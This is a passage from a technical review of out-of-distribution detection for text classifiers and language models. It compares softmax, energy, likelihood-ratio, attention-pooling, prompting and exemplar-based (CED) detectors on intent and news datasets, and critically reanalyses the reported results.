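$$\text{MSP}(x)=\max_c \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_{j} e^{f_j(x)}} .$$

The energy score uses the same logits but doesn't convert them to probabilities:

$$\text{Energy}(x)=\log\sum_c e^{f_c(x)} .$$

High values indicate an ID input in both cases, so an anomaly score needs a minus sign.

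MSP and energy can disagree because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose the bank's classifier gives a transfer request logits of 8 for transfers and 2 for lost cards, and gives the balance question 3 and −3. Both differences are 6, so MSP is 0.998 for both requests. The energy scores still differ, at 8.00 and 3.00, because the balance question has much less evidence for either class.

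After ten epochs of cross-entropy training, energy did better than MSP on the news split, with an FPR95 of 54.1% against 67.6%. Both did worse than the two distance scores on the same fine-tuned model. These results support training, but they give little reason to prefer the classifier's output to its embeddings.

Neither score is available from a frozen encoder such as RoBERTa, because pretraining does not produce a logit for "transfer". A new classification head starts with random weights, and its outputs are meaningless until someone trains it on labelled examples. Training only the head would leave the embeddings unchanged, but the detector would still need labels and weight updates.

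A decoder model has an output layer that gives a logit to every token in its vocabulary. Liu and colleagues used this layer in place of a classification head by taking the logit of the first token of each class name. If two names began with the same token, they renamed one of the classes. This let them compute MSP and energy scores on frozen LLaMA models without training a new head.

MSP and energy performed poorly with the frozen model. On the OOD banking requests in CLINC150, the 65-billion-parameter model had an FPR95 of 60.4% with MSP and 61.4% with energy, compared with 20.0% with cosine distance. With the 7-billion-parameter model, both scores had an FPR95 above 81%. MSP also did poorly on out-of-domain inputs, falling below chance on 20NewsGroups with the smallest model. The frozen model's embeddings evidently contain information about the shift that these logits do not. Liu and colleagues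 report that fine-tuning significantly improves same-domain detection in LLaMA, as it did in RoBERTa.

### A ratio between two language models

Language models also assign probabilities to whole texts, and using these requires no class labels. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, compare the probability of an input under two versions of one model. One is the base model, with weights $\theta$. The other, with weights $\theta'$, is a copy fine-tuned on the ID texts. The anomaly score is

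$$S(x)=\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta'}(x)} .$$

A left-to-right model computes the probability of a text one token at a time, each given the tokens before it. The logarithm of the score is therefore a sum over the text:

$$\log S(x)=\sum_{t}\Big[\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\log p_{\theta'}(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big].$$

Each term is negative if fine-tuning made that token more likely. An ID text should collect many negative terms and get a low score.

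Flagging texts that have low probability under the fine-tuned model alone can mislead, because a text can be improbable just from being long or containing a rare name. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives the balance question a log-probability of −17 and gives a long transfer request with an unusual surname −28. The genuine request then seems more anomalous. If the base model gives them −20 and −45, the log-ratios of base to fine-tuned probability are −3 and −17, and the higher ratio marks the balance question as more anomalous. The surname made the request less likely under both models, so the ratio removes most of its effect.

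The theoretical argument comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. If the true distributions of ID and OOD texts were known, a threshold on $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$ would catch at least as many OOD texts as any other test with the same false-alarm rate. Nobody knows $p_{\text{out}}$, so Zhang and colleagues substitute the base model's probability, assuming that OOD inputs will be ordinary human language. Using only one model's probability amounts to assuming that every string of characters is equally likely as an OOD input, which is far less plausible.

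The lemma's guarantee does not hold when both distributions are estimates. In the toy example, fine-tuning also raised the probability the model assigns to the balance question, because the model learned how bank customers write. The more an OOD request resembles the ID data in style, the more fine-tuning raises its probability, and the less the ratio separates it from ID requests.

### Results on requests to assistants

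Zhang and colleagues tested the ratio on three collections of user requests. ROSTD has 13 ID classes and a separate set of OOD requests. Snips has seven classes and no OOD requests, so they held out the weather and restaurant-booking requests as OOD. CLINC150 has 150 ID classes and a separate set of out-of-scope requests. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) describes one common version of its test set, with 4,500 ID and 1,000 OOD requests.

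They also reran a detector by Podolskiy and colleagues that trains on class labels and then measures Mahalanobis distance. Its results show how well a detector can do with labels on the same splits. Each cell gives AUROC and FPR95, and the two middle columns use the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

| Dataset | One model's likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Label-trained distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.960, 16.8% | 0.994, 2.3% | 0.998, 0.8% |
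| Snips | 0.912, 39.1% | 0.993, 2.9% | 0.978, 12.0% |
| CLINC150 | 0.821, 53.8% | 0.917, 38.4% | 0.982, 9.2% |

The ratio beats plain likelihood on all three datasets, and on Snips it also beats the label-trained detector. On CLINC150, however, the ratio would miss 384 of every 1,000 OOD requests, while the label-trained detector would miss 92.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that Podolskiy and colleagues' method benefits from the extra label information that CLINC150's larger number of classes provides. But its FPR95 is about the same on CLINC150 as on Snips, while the ratio's FPR95 is thirteen times as high on CLINC150 as on Snips. Something about CLINC150 seems to make the ratio perform worse.

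One possible explanation is the breadth of the fine-tuning data. A model fine-tuned on 150 kinds of request has learned how people talk to assistants in general, so it assigns higher probability to out-of-scope requests too. The dataset may also be harder, in which case the labels would be keeping the other detector's error rate down. Rerunning both detectors on CLINC150 with most of the ID classes removed would help separate these explanations.

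Using a larger model doesn't solve the problem. Jin and colleagues earlier found the ratio inferior to a contrastive method when they used GPT-2, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the better results to larger models. Moving from GPT-2 to Llama 2 may well have helped, but increasing the size from 7 to 13 billion parameters did not, as the AUROC on CLINC150 went from 0.917 to 0.915.

### Banking77 and a different metric

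Banking77 is closer to the bank's own problem. *DROID* (2025) trains a detector on a quarter, half or three quarters of the classes and treats the rest as unknown. It reports F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, separately for known and unknown requests. In one version of the system, trained with 80% of the labels and 200 extra examples that stand in for OOD text, the results were:

| Known classes | F1, known requests | F1, unknown requests |
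|---|---|---|
| 25% | 87.5% | 94.0% |
| 50% | 88.0% | 89.4% |
| 75% | 89.0% | 88.1% |

Detection seems to get worse as the number of known classes grows, but F1 also depends on how many unknown requests the test set contains. Suppose every class has the same number of test requests. With a quarter of the classes known, a detector that flagged everything would have a precision of 75%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 85.7%. With three quarters known, its F1 would be 40%. The 88.1% is therefore a larger improvement over flagging everything than the 94.0% is.

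F1 also measures performance at one threshold, so these figures can't be converted to AUROC or FPR95, or compared directly with a frozen detector's AUROC. They do show that a trained system can do well on fine-grained banking requests.

Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*, argue that detectors based on multi-class classification get worse as known classes are added. Their method instead treats all known requests as one group. It embeds them with MiniLM, a small sentence encoder, learns boundaries around several clusters of embeddings and rejects any request that falls outside them. They report that it gave the best results of the methods they compared on CLINC150, Banking77 and StackOverflow. If these results hold up, much of the benefit of training could come from a better boundary, without adapting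 a large model.

### Where the ratio fails

The base model represents OOD data well only if that data looks like ordinary language, and spam often doesn't. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on legitimate messages only and treated spam as OOD. On a collection of text messages, the 7-billion-parameter model's likelihood ratio had an FPR95 of 48.7%, worse than the 8.8% for the likelihood from one model.

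They point out that spammers misspell words on purpose to get past filters. A misspelling is unlikely under both models, so dividing one probability by the other removes the sign that the message is spam. On the Enron emails the order was reversed, with 4.3% for the ratio and 79.8% for plain likelihood. An operator would need to know what kind of spam to expect before choosing between the two scores.

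Fine-tuning the other model on spam reduced the ratio's FPR95 on text messages to zero. This replaces the assumption about OOD data with examples of it, which makes the task much easier but does not help detect anomalies that nobody has collected.

The ratio also did poorly on short questions. Zhang and colleagues used it to detect questions about other subjects with MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to solve mathematics problems. With problems from the MATH dataset as ID and yes-or-no questions from BoolQ as OOD, the ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of 0.13, so it usually ranked the mathematics problems as more anomalous than the BoolQ questions.

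They therefore let the fine-tuned model answer first and included the answer in the score. The answer can help reveal that a question is out-of-distribution. For example, when asked whether there are nuclear power plants in the US, MetaMath calculates the percentage of states that have one. Scoring the answer given the question raised the AUROC on BoolQ to 0.75.

The best score depended on the model, though. For a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on law, scoring the answer given the question had an AUROC of 0.13 on BoolQ, while scoring the answer by itself had 0.89. Scoring the answer by itself was the safest option overall, with an AUROC of at least 0.61 in the main results, but it fell to 0.50 for the larger MetaMath model on one pair of datasets. Without OOD examples, a user would have had no obvious way to know which score to use.

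### The cost of two models

Zhang and colleagues argue that the ratio needs no extra training because many operators already have both a base model and a fine-tuned one. That is true only if the fine-tuning data matches what the operator wants to count as ID. A bank whose assistant runs on a general-purpose model would have to fine-tune a copy on its own requests.

The ratio usually takes less memory than two full models. Most of the experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the base weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. An operator can store one copy of the base weights and switch the matrices on or off to obtain either model. But MetaMath's developers changed all the weights, so the ratio needs two full copies for that model.

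Each input still has to go through the network twice. On the same model, this takes much less computation than CED, which needs up to 31 passes for a new request. But CED can run on RoBERTa-base, which has about 125 million parameters. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so two passes through a 7-billion-parameter model take about as much as 112 passes through RoBERTa-base. CED on the small model would take less computation even if joining doubled the length of every text.

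### Training only the pooling

A detector can be trained without changing the language model. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model frozen and learns how to combine its token vectors, because mean pooling can give two very different texts the same average.

In the paper's toy example, every ID text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every OOD text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so no distance between the averages can separate them.

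AP-OOD replaces the average with attention pooling, which gives more weight to tokens that match a learned vector $w$. If the columns of $Z$ are the token vectors of a text, the pooled vector is

$$\bar z = Z\,\text{softmax}(\beta Z^\top w),$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly the weights favour the best match. Take $w=(1,1)$ and $\beta=1$. The two ID tokens have dot products of 2 and −2 with $w$, so the first gets 98% of the weight, and the pooled vector's dot product with $w$ is 1.93. Both OOD tokens have a dot product of 0, so their pooled value is 0. The groups are now clearly apart.

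AP-OOD pools all the ID training tokens in the same way to get a reference value, then takes the squared difference between the text's value and that reference. It repeats this for several learned vectors and adds up the results. Setting $\beta=0$ makes the weights equal, and with as many vectors as embedding dimensions, the formula can then reproduce the Mahalanobis distance for mean-pooled embeddings. Training chooses vectors that keep ID texts close to the reference. A penalty prevents the vectors from shrinking to zero, which would make every distance zero.

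The main test used PEGASUS, a model already fine-tuned to summarise news articles from the XSUM dataset. Across four OOD datasets, AP-OOD had an average FPR95 of 4.7% on the input embeddings, compared with 39.7% for Mahalanobis distance and 60.6% for nearest neighbours. The hardest OOD dataset was also news, from CNN and the Daily Mail. AP-OOD missed 12.9% of these articles, while Mahalanobis distance missed 92.2%.

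Results were much weaker for English-to-French translation. AP-OOD again had the best average, but its FPR95 was 75.3% on input embeddings and 70.4% on output embeddings. Learned pooling may recover a lot of information in some settings and very little in others.

Hofmann and colleagues tested summarisation, translation and audio, but not short requests to an assistant. Averaging hides fewer tokens in a question of five or six words, so the bank might gain less than the summarisation results suggest. AP-OOD also requires training, though only 1,000 steps on stored embeddings, with about as many learned parameters as the Mahalanobis covariance matrix has entries.

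### Asking a language model directly

The most direct option is to give a strong language model the list of supported request types, perhaps with a few exemplars of each, and ask whether a new request belongs to any of them. This requires no training or reference embeddings. A class description can also state a boundary that a few hundred past requests might leave unclear, for example that questions about transfer fees count as transfers but questions about balances do not.

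The LLaMA results for MSP and energy are not evidence against prompting. The template that Liu and colleagues used contained only the input and a place for the output, so the frozen model was given no list of classes. A low probability for the word "transfer" could mean only that the prompt didn't tell the model to reply with a category name. Their models are also from 2023, and current ones follow such instructions far better.

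A practical disadvantage of prompting is that a yes-or-no answer fixes the balance between missed OOD requests and false alarms. A bank that wants to accept 95% of legitimate requests needs a score it can threshold. The bank could ask the model for a numerical confidence, or use the probability of the answer token if the provider makes it available, but it would need to check either one on held-out requests.

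Long prompts also cost money. With 150 classes and five ten-token exemplars per class, every request would include 7,500 tokens of exemplars, though a provider may be able to reuse the computation for the unchanging part. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) suggests a cheaper approach, using uncertainty to decide when to call the large model. A distance-based detector could handle the clear cases and leave the borderline ones to the prompted large model.

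### Labels, access and new classes

The options differ most in what an operator has to have before starting, and in how much work a change to the service creates.

| Option | Class labels | Training | Access needed | Passes per input | When the bank adds a class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in a label-trained model | Yes | Usually the whole model | Weights | 1 | Retrain |
| MSP or energy | Yes | Model or output layer | Class logits | 1 | Retrain |
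| Likelihood ratio | No | Language model, on ID text | Token probabilities from two models | 2 | Fine-tune again |
| AP-OOD | No | Pooling only | Every token's embedding | 1 | Refit the pooling |
| Prompting | Class names or exemplars | None | Text output | 1, with a long prompt | Edit the prompt |

Training a small model takes fairly little computing time. Uppaal and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base for ten epochs in 8 to 12 hours on one consumer graphics card, and one epoch gave most of the benefit on the news split. Labeling is often the larger task, since someone has to sort the bank's past requests and keep the categories up to date.

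A frozen detector has its clearest advantage when the service changes. If the bank starts to answer balance questions, it can add some examples to the reference set and recompute the statistics the same day. It could do the same with a fine-tuned model's embeddings, but that model was never trained to separate balance questions from other unfamiliar requests. The new examples might fall in the same gap between clusters as questions about mortgages, and the detector would then start to accept mortgage questions too.

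## How much do the exemplars add?

CED makes extra passes through the model, which are justified only if it catches many more OOD requests than a plain distance does. In Hakyung Lee and colleagues' main experiment, it caught many more with two encoders but barely more with the third, which was by far the best of the three even without CED.

### Six datasets and three encoders

Four of the datasets contain requests to assistants (CLINC150, ROSTD, Banking77 and Snips), and two contain news (AGNews and News Category, the HuffPost collection). The three encoders, all kept frozen, were RoBERTa-base, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, a service that returns only vectors. Hakyung Lee and colleagues added CED to three base scores: Mahalanobis distance, nearest-neighbour distance with $k = 10$, and FLatS, a likelihood ratio computed from embeddings.

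The table gives FPR95 for nearest-neighbour distance, first without CED and then with it.

| Dataset | RoBERTa-base | Llama 3 8B | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 70.7% → 64.5% | 80.7% → 62.7% | 8.6% → 6.9% |
| ROSTD | 18.5% → 9.9% | 30.4% → 18.2% | 0.2% → 0.2% |
| Banking77 | 89.4% → 84.1% | 92.4% → 82.1% | 29.1% → 26.9% |
| Snips | 62.0% → 37.4% | 65.2% → 38.0% | 3.2% → 3.2% |
| News Category | 84.6% → 82.9% | 87.7% → 84.8% | 51.0% → 50.6% |
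| AGNews | 81.9% → 75.8% | 83.2% → 72.6% | 52.3% → 52.9% |
| Published average | 67.8% → 59.1% | 73.3% → 59.7% | 24.1% → 23.0% |

Snips accounts for nearly half of the average gain on RoBERTa. Its test set has only 187 OOD requests, of which the plain distance accepted 116 and CED accepted 70. Without Snips, the average gain falls from about nine points to under six on RoBERTa, and from about fourteen to eleven on Llama. The smallest gain on RoBERTa was on News Category, where CED added less than two points and still missed more than four out of five OOD articles.

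The table gives CED's average with the OpenAI encoder as 23.0%, but the six entries above it average 23.5%. Unless one of those entries is a misprint, CED gained about 0.6 of a point with this encoder. On AGNews, CED did slightly worse than the plain distance, accepting 1,904 of the 3,600 OOD articles instead of 1,881. FLatS also got slightly worse on AGNews with the OpenAI encoder.

Those are the only two losses, though, in 54 comparisons across all encoders and base scores. CED lowered FPR95 in 50 comparisons and tied in two. Many of the gains are small, but chance is not a plausible explanation for so many of them.

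Hakyung Lee and colleagues also report that CED increased the contrast between ID and OOD requests. On ROSTD, the average Mahalanobis score of OOD requests was 3.23 times that of ID requests without CED and 5.74 times with it. This ratio is a poor measure of detection because it can rise without changing the ranking. If the averages were 1 and 3.23, for example, subtracting 0.53 from every score would also raise the ratio to 5.74. The drop in FPR95 on ROSTD, from 31.3% to 16.4% for Mahalanobis distance on RoBERTa, is better evidence.

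### Oracles matter, auxiliaries barely do

CED selects oracles close to the input and auxiliaries far away on the opposite side. To test these selection rules, Hakyung Lee and colleagues replaced each kind of exemplar with random ones, using RoBERTa on AGNews.

| Oracles | Auxiliaries | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest three | Far and opposite | 0.7357 | 76.0% |
| Nearest three | Random | 0.7334 | 76.7% |
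| Random, from the nearest class | Far and opposite | 0.6693 | 84.4% |
| Random, from the nearest class | Random | 0.6670 | 84.9% |
| Random, from any class | Far and opposite | 0.6695 | 84.4% |
| Random, from any class | Random | 0.6672 | 85.0% |

Choosing the auxiliaries by the rule raised AUROC by 0.0023 in all three pairs of rows, whichever oracles were used. That consistency suggests the effect may well be real, but it amounts to 24 articles out of 3,600 at the 95% threshold. Theorem 1 is about this choice, so even if its proof were sound, it would explain a very small part of the result. Heeyoung Lee and colleagues had also found that the source of the auxiliaries hardly mattered when they used MixDiff on images.

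This could greatly reduce CED's compute. If any auxiliaries work, an operator can use the same five for every request and store the joined exemplars in advance, which leaves six passes per request. The ablation doesn't quite test this, because it is unclear whether the random auxiliaries changed from input to input.

The oracles look far more important, since using random ones lowers AUROC by about 0.066, but that drop probably overstates how much the close oracles contribute. CED subtracts the oracles' distances from the input's distance. If it draws three new texts at random for each input, it subtracts a number unrelated to that input. The random-oracle versions therefore lose whatever information the close oracles provided, and their scores are also noisier than they would be with no oracles.

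The results fit this account. Plain nearest-neighbour distance has an FPR95 of 81.9%, better than the 84.4% for CED with random oracles on the same data. Hakyung Lee and colleagues don't state which base score the ablation used, but its 76.0% is close to the 75.8% for nearest neighbours with CED. Good oracles and auxiliaries together lower FPR95 by about six points compared with the plain distance, though the improvement looks like more than eight points when random oracles are the baseline. A fairer control would use the same three random oracles for every input, because their own distances would then be constant and wouldn't affect the ranking.

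Drawing the random oracles from the nearest class was no better than drawing them from all classes. Hakyung Lee and colleagues suggest this is because the frozen model clusters the classes poorly. If so, restricting the three nearest texts to one class may also help little, and the method might work about as well for a bank that has never labelled its requests. But no experiment compares the three nearest texts in one class with the three nearest overall.

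### Does joining the texts help?

The ablation can't show how much the exemplars add, because every row includes joined texts. Random auxiliaries may work nearly as well as chosen ones because any third text makes the difference between an input and its oracle clearer, or because the joined term contributes very little and the oracle term accounts for most of the performance.

Testing the score with $\beta = 0$ would show how much the joined text adds. The score would then be the input's distance minus $\alpha$ times the average distance of its oracles, which needs only one pass per request. Hakyung Lee and colleagues report no result for this version. They plot how performance varies with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on CLINC150 and News Category, and describe CED as better than the base scores at every setting, but they don't give the numbers needed to separate the effects of the two terms.

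The local outlier factor, one of the paper's baselines, compares how sparse the reference set is around an input with how sparse it is around the input's neighbours. This is similar to the oracle term but involves no joining. On Snips with RoBERTa, it accepted 70 of the 187 OOD requests, as many as nearest-neighbour distance with CED. So this much older method matched CED's largest gain in the RoBERTa results in a single pass.

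On ROSTD, the local outlier factor had an FPR95 of 62.6%, against 9.9% for nearest neighbours with CED. Its average over the six datasets was also worse than that of the plain nearest-neighbour distance. The local outlier factor differs in detail from CED's oracle term, so its results can't replace the missing $\beta = 0$ result. Saghir later tested CED separately on Qwen models, with the score's constants fixed.

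Hakyung Lee and colleagues also varied the number of exemplars on Snips, again with RoBERTa and nearest-neighbour distance. Performance improved as they added oracles and auxiliaries, and was best at the largest numbers they tried. More oracles give a steadier estimate of how unusual the input's neighbourhood is, so some of that improvement might be possible without joining texts. CED gained most on Snips, so adding exemplars may also help less on other data.

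### How the constants were chosen

Hakyung Lee and colleagues kept the best values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method, but they don't say which data they used to decide which values were best. Their appendix lists validation sets for the six datasets but no OOD examples set aside for tuning.

If the constants were picked on the test data, the comparison favours CED, because the plain distances have no such constants to tune. Setting $\alpha=\beta=0$ gives the plain distance, so a test-set search that included this setting could not do worse than the baseline on the measure it optimised.

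The two losses on AGNews make it less likely that the constants were tuned for FPR95 separately on each test set, because that tuning would have set both to zero and produced a tie. The search must have used other data, a different measure such as AUROC, constants shared between datasets, or a grid without zero. The losses don't rule out some use of OOD test examples.

A favourable choice of constants would probably matter little for Llama and RoBERTa, if CED does beat the base scores at every setting in the sensitivity plots. Two constants also can't fit thousands of test texts very closely. With the OpenAI encoder, though, the average gain is only around half a point, and such a choice could explain most of it.

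Two of the baseline results are also hard to reconcile. On ROSTD with RoBERTa, nearest-neighbour distance had an FPR95 of 18.5% and cosine distance 96.2%. If both used embeddings scaled to length one, they would differ mainly in the number of neighbours, which hardly seems enough to explain the gap. The nearest-neighbour version may have used unscaled embeddings, or the two may have compared inputs with different reference texts, and anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which.

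The appendix describes 50 of Banking77's 77 classes as ID and "the remaining 22" as OOD, which leaves five unaccounted for. The published rates match 27 OOD classes with 40 test requests each, or 1,080 in total, so the 22 is probably a mistake.

### A different encoder makes more difference

RoBERTa with nearest-neighbour distance accepted 965 of those 1,080 banking requests, and adding CED reduced this to 908. Replacing RoBERTa with the OpenAI encoder reduced it to 314 without CED and 291 with it.

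The other datasets show the same pattern. Changing from RoBERTa to the OpenAI encoder lowered the average FPR95 of nearest-neighbour distance by 44 points, about five times as much as adding CED to RoBERTa did. On every dataset, nearest-neighbour distance without CED also did better with the OpenAI encoder than the best CED result with either of the other encoders.

With a good encoder, the choice of distance also mattered more than CED. With OpenAI's vectors, Mahalanobis distance had an average FPR95 of 40.5%, compared with 24.1% for nearest neighbours. CED lowered the Mahalanobis figure by less than one percentage point.

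CED adds little to a strong encoder. On ROSTD and Snips, it had little room to help, because the OpenAI detector already missed almost nothing on ROSTD and only six requests on Snips. On the two news datasets, the detector missed about half of the OOD articles, yet CED still made almost no difference, possibly because a good encoder already puts into a single vector most of what CED extracts by comparing joined texts. CLINC150 is a partial exception, as CED cut the missed requests from 86 to 69 per thousand.

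The bank might want to avoid an outside service for reasons such as privacy. It could run Llama 3 itself, but that model's plain distances did worse on average than RoBERTa-base's, even though Llama 3 has over sixty times as many parameters. Hakyung Lee and colleagues think that the last-token vector may not capture enough of the text.

### What makes an encoder good at this?

Two anomaly detection benchmarks suggest a different explanation, that Llama never learned to produce vectors for whole texts. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) compared 33 kinds of embedding, each combined with ten detectors, on twelve tasks. In each task, the detector is first given only normal texts, such as psychology abstracts, and then has to pick out texts of other classes, such as abstracts from other sciences.

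Several of the embeddings come from versions of the same Llama model at different stages of adaptation. The first stage trains the model to predict hidden tokens. A later one uses supervised contrastive training. Averaging the AUROC values that Xiao and Fan publish over the twelve tasks gives these results:

| Encoder | Pooling | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Mean | 0.677 |
| Llama 2 7B, hidden-token training only | Last token | 0.607 |
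| Llama 2 7B, supervised contrastive | Last token | 0.808 |
| Llama 3 8B, hidden-token training only | Last token | 0.756 |
| Llama 3 8B, supervised contrastive | Last token | 0.792 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Chosen by OpenAI | 0.761 |

Without contrastive training, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 did worse than BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters. Contrastive training raised Llama 2's score by twenty points. The pooling rule was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. Last-token pooling beat mean pooling for most of the models Xiao and Fan tested, although all of these had at least some adaptation for embedding, unlike the Llama 3 in the CED experiment.

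The developer of the encoder does this contrastive training once, on general data, so the detector remains training-free from the bank's point of view.

*NLP-ADBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) ran eight detectors on vectors from BERT-base and from OpenAI's larger text-embedding-3-large, using datasets with one class held out as the anomaly. On AGNews, with world news as the anomaly, the AUROC of the local outlier factor rose from 0.743 with BERT's vectors to 0.891 with OpenAI's. It rose on all eight datasets, by 13 points on average. The same was true of LUNAR, which trains a small network on the distances between an input and its neighbours.

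Detectors that don't use neighbours benefited less reliably from the better vectors. Deep SVDD, which learns a sphere around the normal data, fell from 0.667 to 0.468 on AGNews. A few entries in different rows of the results are identical to four decimals, which could be a copying error, so the broad pattern is more trustworthy than any single figure. That pattern gives some support to stored exemplars in their simplest form, because a method that compares an input with its nearest examples seems well suited to exploiting a better encoder.

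Li and colleagues attribute OpenAI's advantage to its longer vectors, which have 3,072 numbers compared with 768 for BERT-base. The Llama results make this doubtful, because all the Llama vectors have 4,096 numbers but range from worse than BERT to better than OpenAI depending on the training.

In *Text-ADBench*, Xiao and Fan found that nearest-neighbour distance had the highest average AUROC, 0.907, when they used the best of 33 embeddings for each task. With BERT, its average was 0.698. The gap shows how much the encoder can matter, but 0.907 is an upper limit because finding the best embedding for each task required labelled anomalies. When scores were averaged over all the embeddings, nearest-neighbour distance came third, behind an autoencoder and the local outlier factor.

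#### The best encoder depends on the anomaly

The ranking of encoders changes with the task, so an operator without labelled anomalies can't simply look up the best one. OpenAI's small model averaged 0.579 on spam text messages, while the contrastively trained Llama 2 reached 0.914. Li and colleagues also found that OpenAI's vectors did poorly on spam messages, where the best detector using them had an AUROC of 0.786, compared with 0.940 for DATE, a detector that trains on the texts themselves. They point out that these messages contain odd strings of digits and abbreviations, which DATE picks up token by token.

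Film reviews were harder still. No embedding averaged above 0.565 when positive IMDB reviews were treated as normal and negative ones as anomalies. Two reviews of the same film probably get similar vectors whether or not the reviewer liked it. Exemplars can't help much if normal texts also vary a lot along the direction that separates them from anomalies.

Xiao and Fan argue that detector and encoder scores follow regular enough patterns that an operator could choose a combination by measuring a few on a new dataset and predicting the rest. Their evidence is that two components account for over 90% of the total in most of the tables of AUROC values. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a single component would account for nearly all of the total in a table where every value was near 0.75. The bank would also need some labelled anomalies to measure even the first few combinations.

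Neither benchmark includes short banking requests, so the CED experiment is still the most direct evidence for the bank. But in both the experiment and the benchmarks, a frozen model's training matters more than its size.

#### A hundred exemplars in one prompt

CED shows the model an input with one exemplar at a time. Xiao and Fan instead put 100 normal texts in a prompt, followed by ten new ones, and asked the model to give each new text an anomaly score between 0 and 1. They compared this method with nearest-neighbour distance on embeddings from the same model families.

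The prompted models did much worse overall than nearest neighbours. Mistral 7B had an average AUROC of 0.559 when prompted and 0.792 with nearest neighbours, and Llama 3 8B had 0.546 and 0.768. But prompted Mistral beat nearest neighbours on film reviews, with 0.731 against 0.547 on IMDB and 0.821 against 0.537 on SST-2. It could evidently distinguish unfavourable reviews from the examples, which were all favourable.

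This is weak evidence about prompting in general. Nearest-neighbour distance used 1,000 reference texts, ten times as many as the prompt contained. Llama 3 also scored exactly 0.500 on three tasks, the score a model gets if it gives every text the same number. Both models are small, and old by 2026 standards. The film-review results suggest where a current model would help most.

### Against a fine-tuned model

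The CED experiment includes no fine-tuned detector. Hakyung Lee and colleagues took several methods normally used after fine-tuning and ran them all on frozen models. Closing the gap to fine-tuned detectors was part of the reason for developing CED, but their tables can't show how far it does so.

On News Category, nearest-neighbour distance on RoBERTa with CED had an FPR95 of 82.9%, while the fine-tuned RoBERTa models of Uppaal and colleagues had between 46.5% and 51.3%. This comparison is rough because the two studies divided the dataset differently. Hakyung Lee and colleagues used five categories as ID, with 68,859 training articles. Uppaal and colleagues grouped the categories themselves and resampled the articles to balance them, which left 64,856 for training. Their frozen model classified 5.0% of ID articles correctly. If that is about chance, as it appears to be, they had far more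 than five ID categories.

The frozen nearest-neighbour results are almost identical, at 84.6% in one study and 84.5% in the other, but this is probably a coincidence, since the studies also used different numbers of neighbours. Fine-tuning might help more or less with five broad categories than it did with many narrow ones. Still, CED lowered the frozen figure by less than two points and fine-tuning lowered it by more than thirty, so a difference in splits would need a very large effect to reverse that order.

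Using a stronger frozen encoder again works better than adding exemplars. OpenAI's vectors with a plain nearest-neighbour distance had an FPR95 of 51.0% on the five-category split, in the range of the fine-tuned RoBERTa models on the other split. On CLINC150, their FPR95 was 8.6%, close to the 9.2% Zhang and colleagues measured for a detector trained on class labels.

### Detecting hallucinated sentences

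Hakyung Lee and colleagues also tested CED on HELM, a benchmark in which three models (GPT-J, Llama 2 7B and OPT-7B) continue Wikipedia passages and people label each generated sentence, about 570 per model, as hallucinated or not. Using Mahalanobis distance and Wikipedia articles as exemplars, CED had a sentence-level AUROC of 0.882 for GPT-J, 0.799 for Llama 2 and 0.910 for OPT. The next-best method for each model was a version of SelfCheckGPT, which samples several answers from the model and checks for contradictions between them. It scored 0.868, 0.764 and 0.810. CED also led by two to five points on whole passages.

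The lead on OPT is large, but the lead on GPT-J is smaller than the standard error of about 0.018 expected from 172 hallucinated and 400 accurate sentences. A bigger problem is that none of the rival methods measures plain distance to the same Wikipedia articles; they use output probabilities, repeated sampling or GPT-4 as a judge. The test therefore can't show whether the exemplars and the joining added anything to Mahalanobis distance. CED may also have had an unfair advantage. The generated passages started from Wikipedia articles, and if the exemplars included those articles, CED could compare a sentence with text about its own subject, which SelfCheckGPT did not have.

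More recent work gets useful results on a similar task with no exemplars at all. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, adapted two OOD scores from image classification, NCI and fDBD. Both treat the choice of each next token as a classification, with one class per token in the vocabulary. If $z$ is the model's final hidden vector, $w_c$ and $b_c$ are the output layer's weights and bias for token $c$, and $\hat c$ is the token with the highest logit, then

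$$\text{NCI}=\cos(w_{\hat c},\,z-\mu)\,\lVert w_{\hat c}\rVert ,\qquad D(z,c)=\frac{\big|(w_{\hat c}-w_c)\cdot z+b_{\hat c}-b_c\big|}{\lVert w_{\hat c}-w_c\rVert}.$$

NCI is high when the hidden vector, measured from a centre $\mu$, points towards the weights of the chosen token. $D$ estimates how far the vector would have to move before token $c$ scored higher than the chosen one. fDBD divides this distance by $\lVert z-\mu\rVert$ and averages it over the strongest alternatives. Both scores are then averaged over the whole answer, and a low value suggests a hallucination.

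In the original image version of NCI, $\mu$ is the mean of the training data. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues estimated it from the training questions of CSQA, a commonsense dataset, and got an AUROC of 0.628 with a small Llama model. The AUROC rose to 0.661 when they calculated $\mu$ from the output layer alone, which puts it at the origin for this model. The reference data made the score worse here, perhaps because one set of questions is a poor sample of everything the model trained on.

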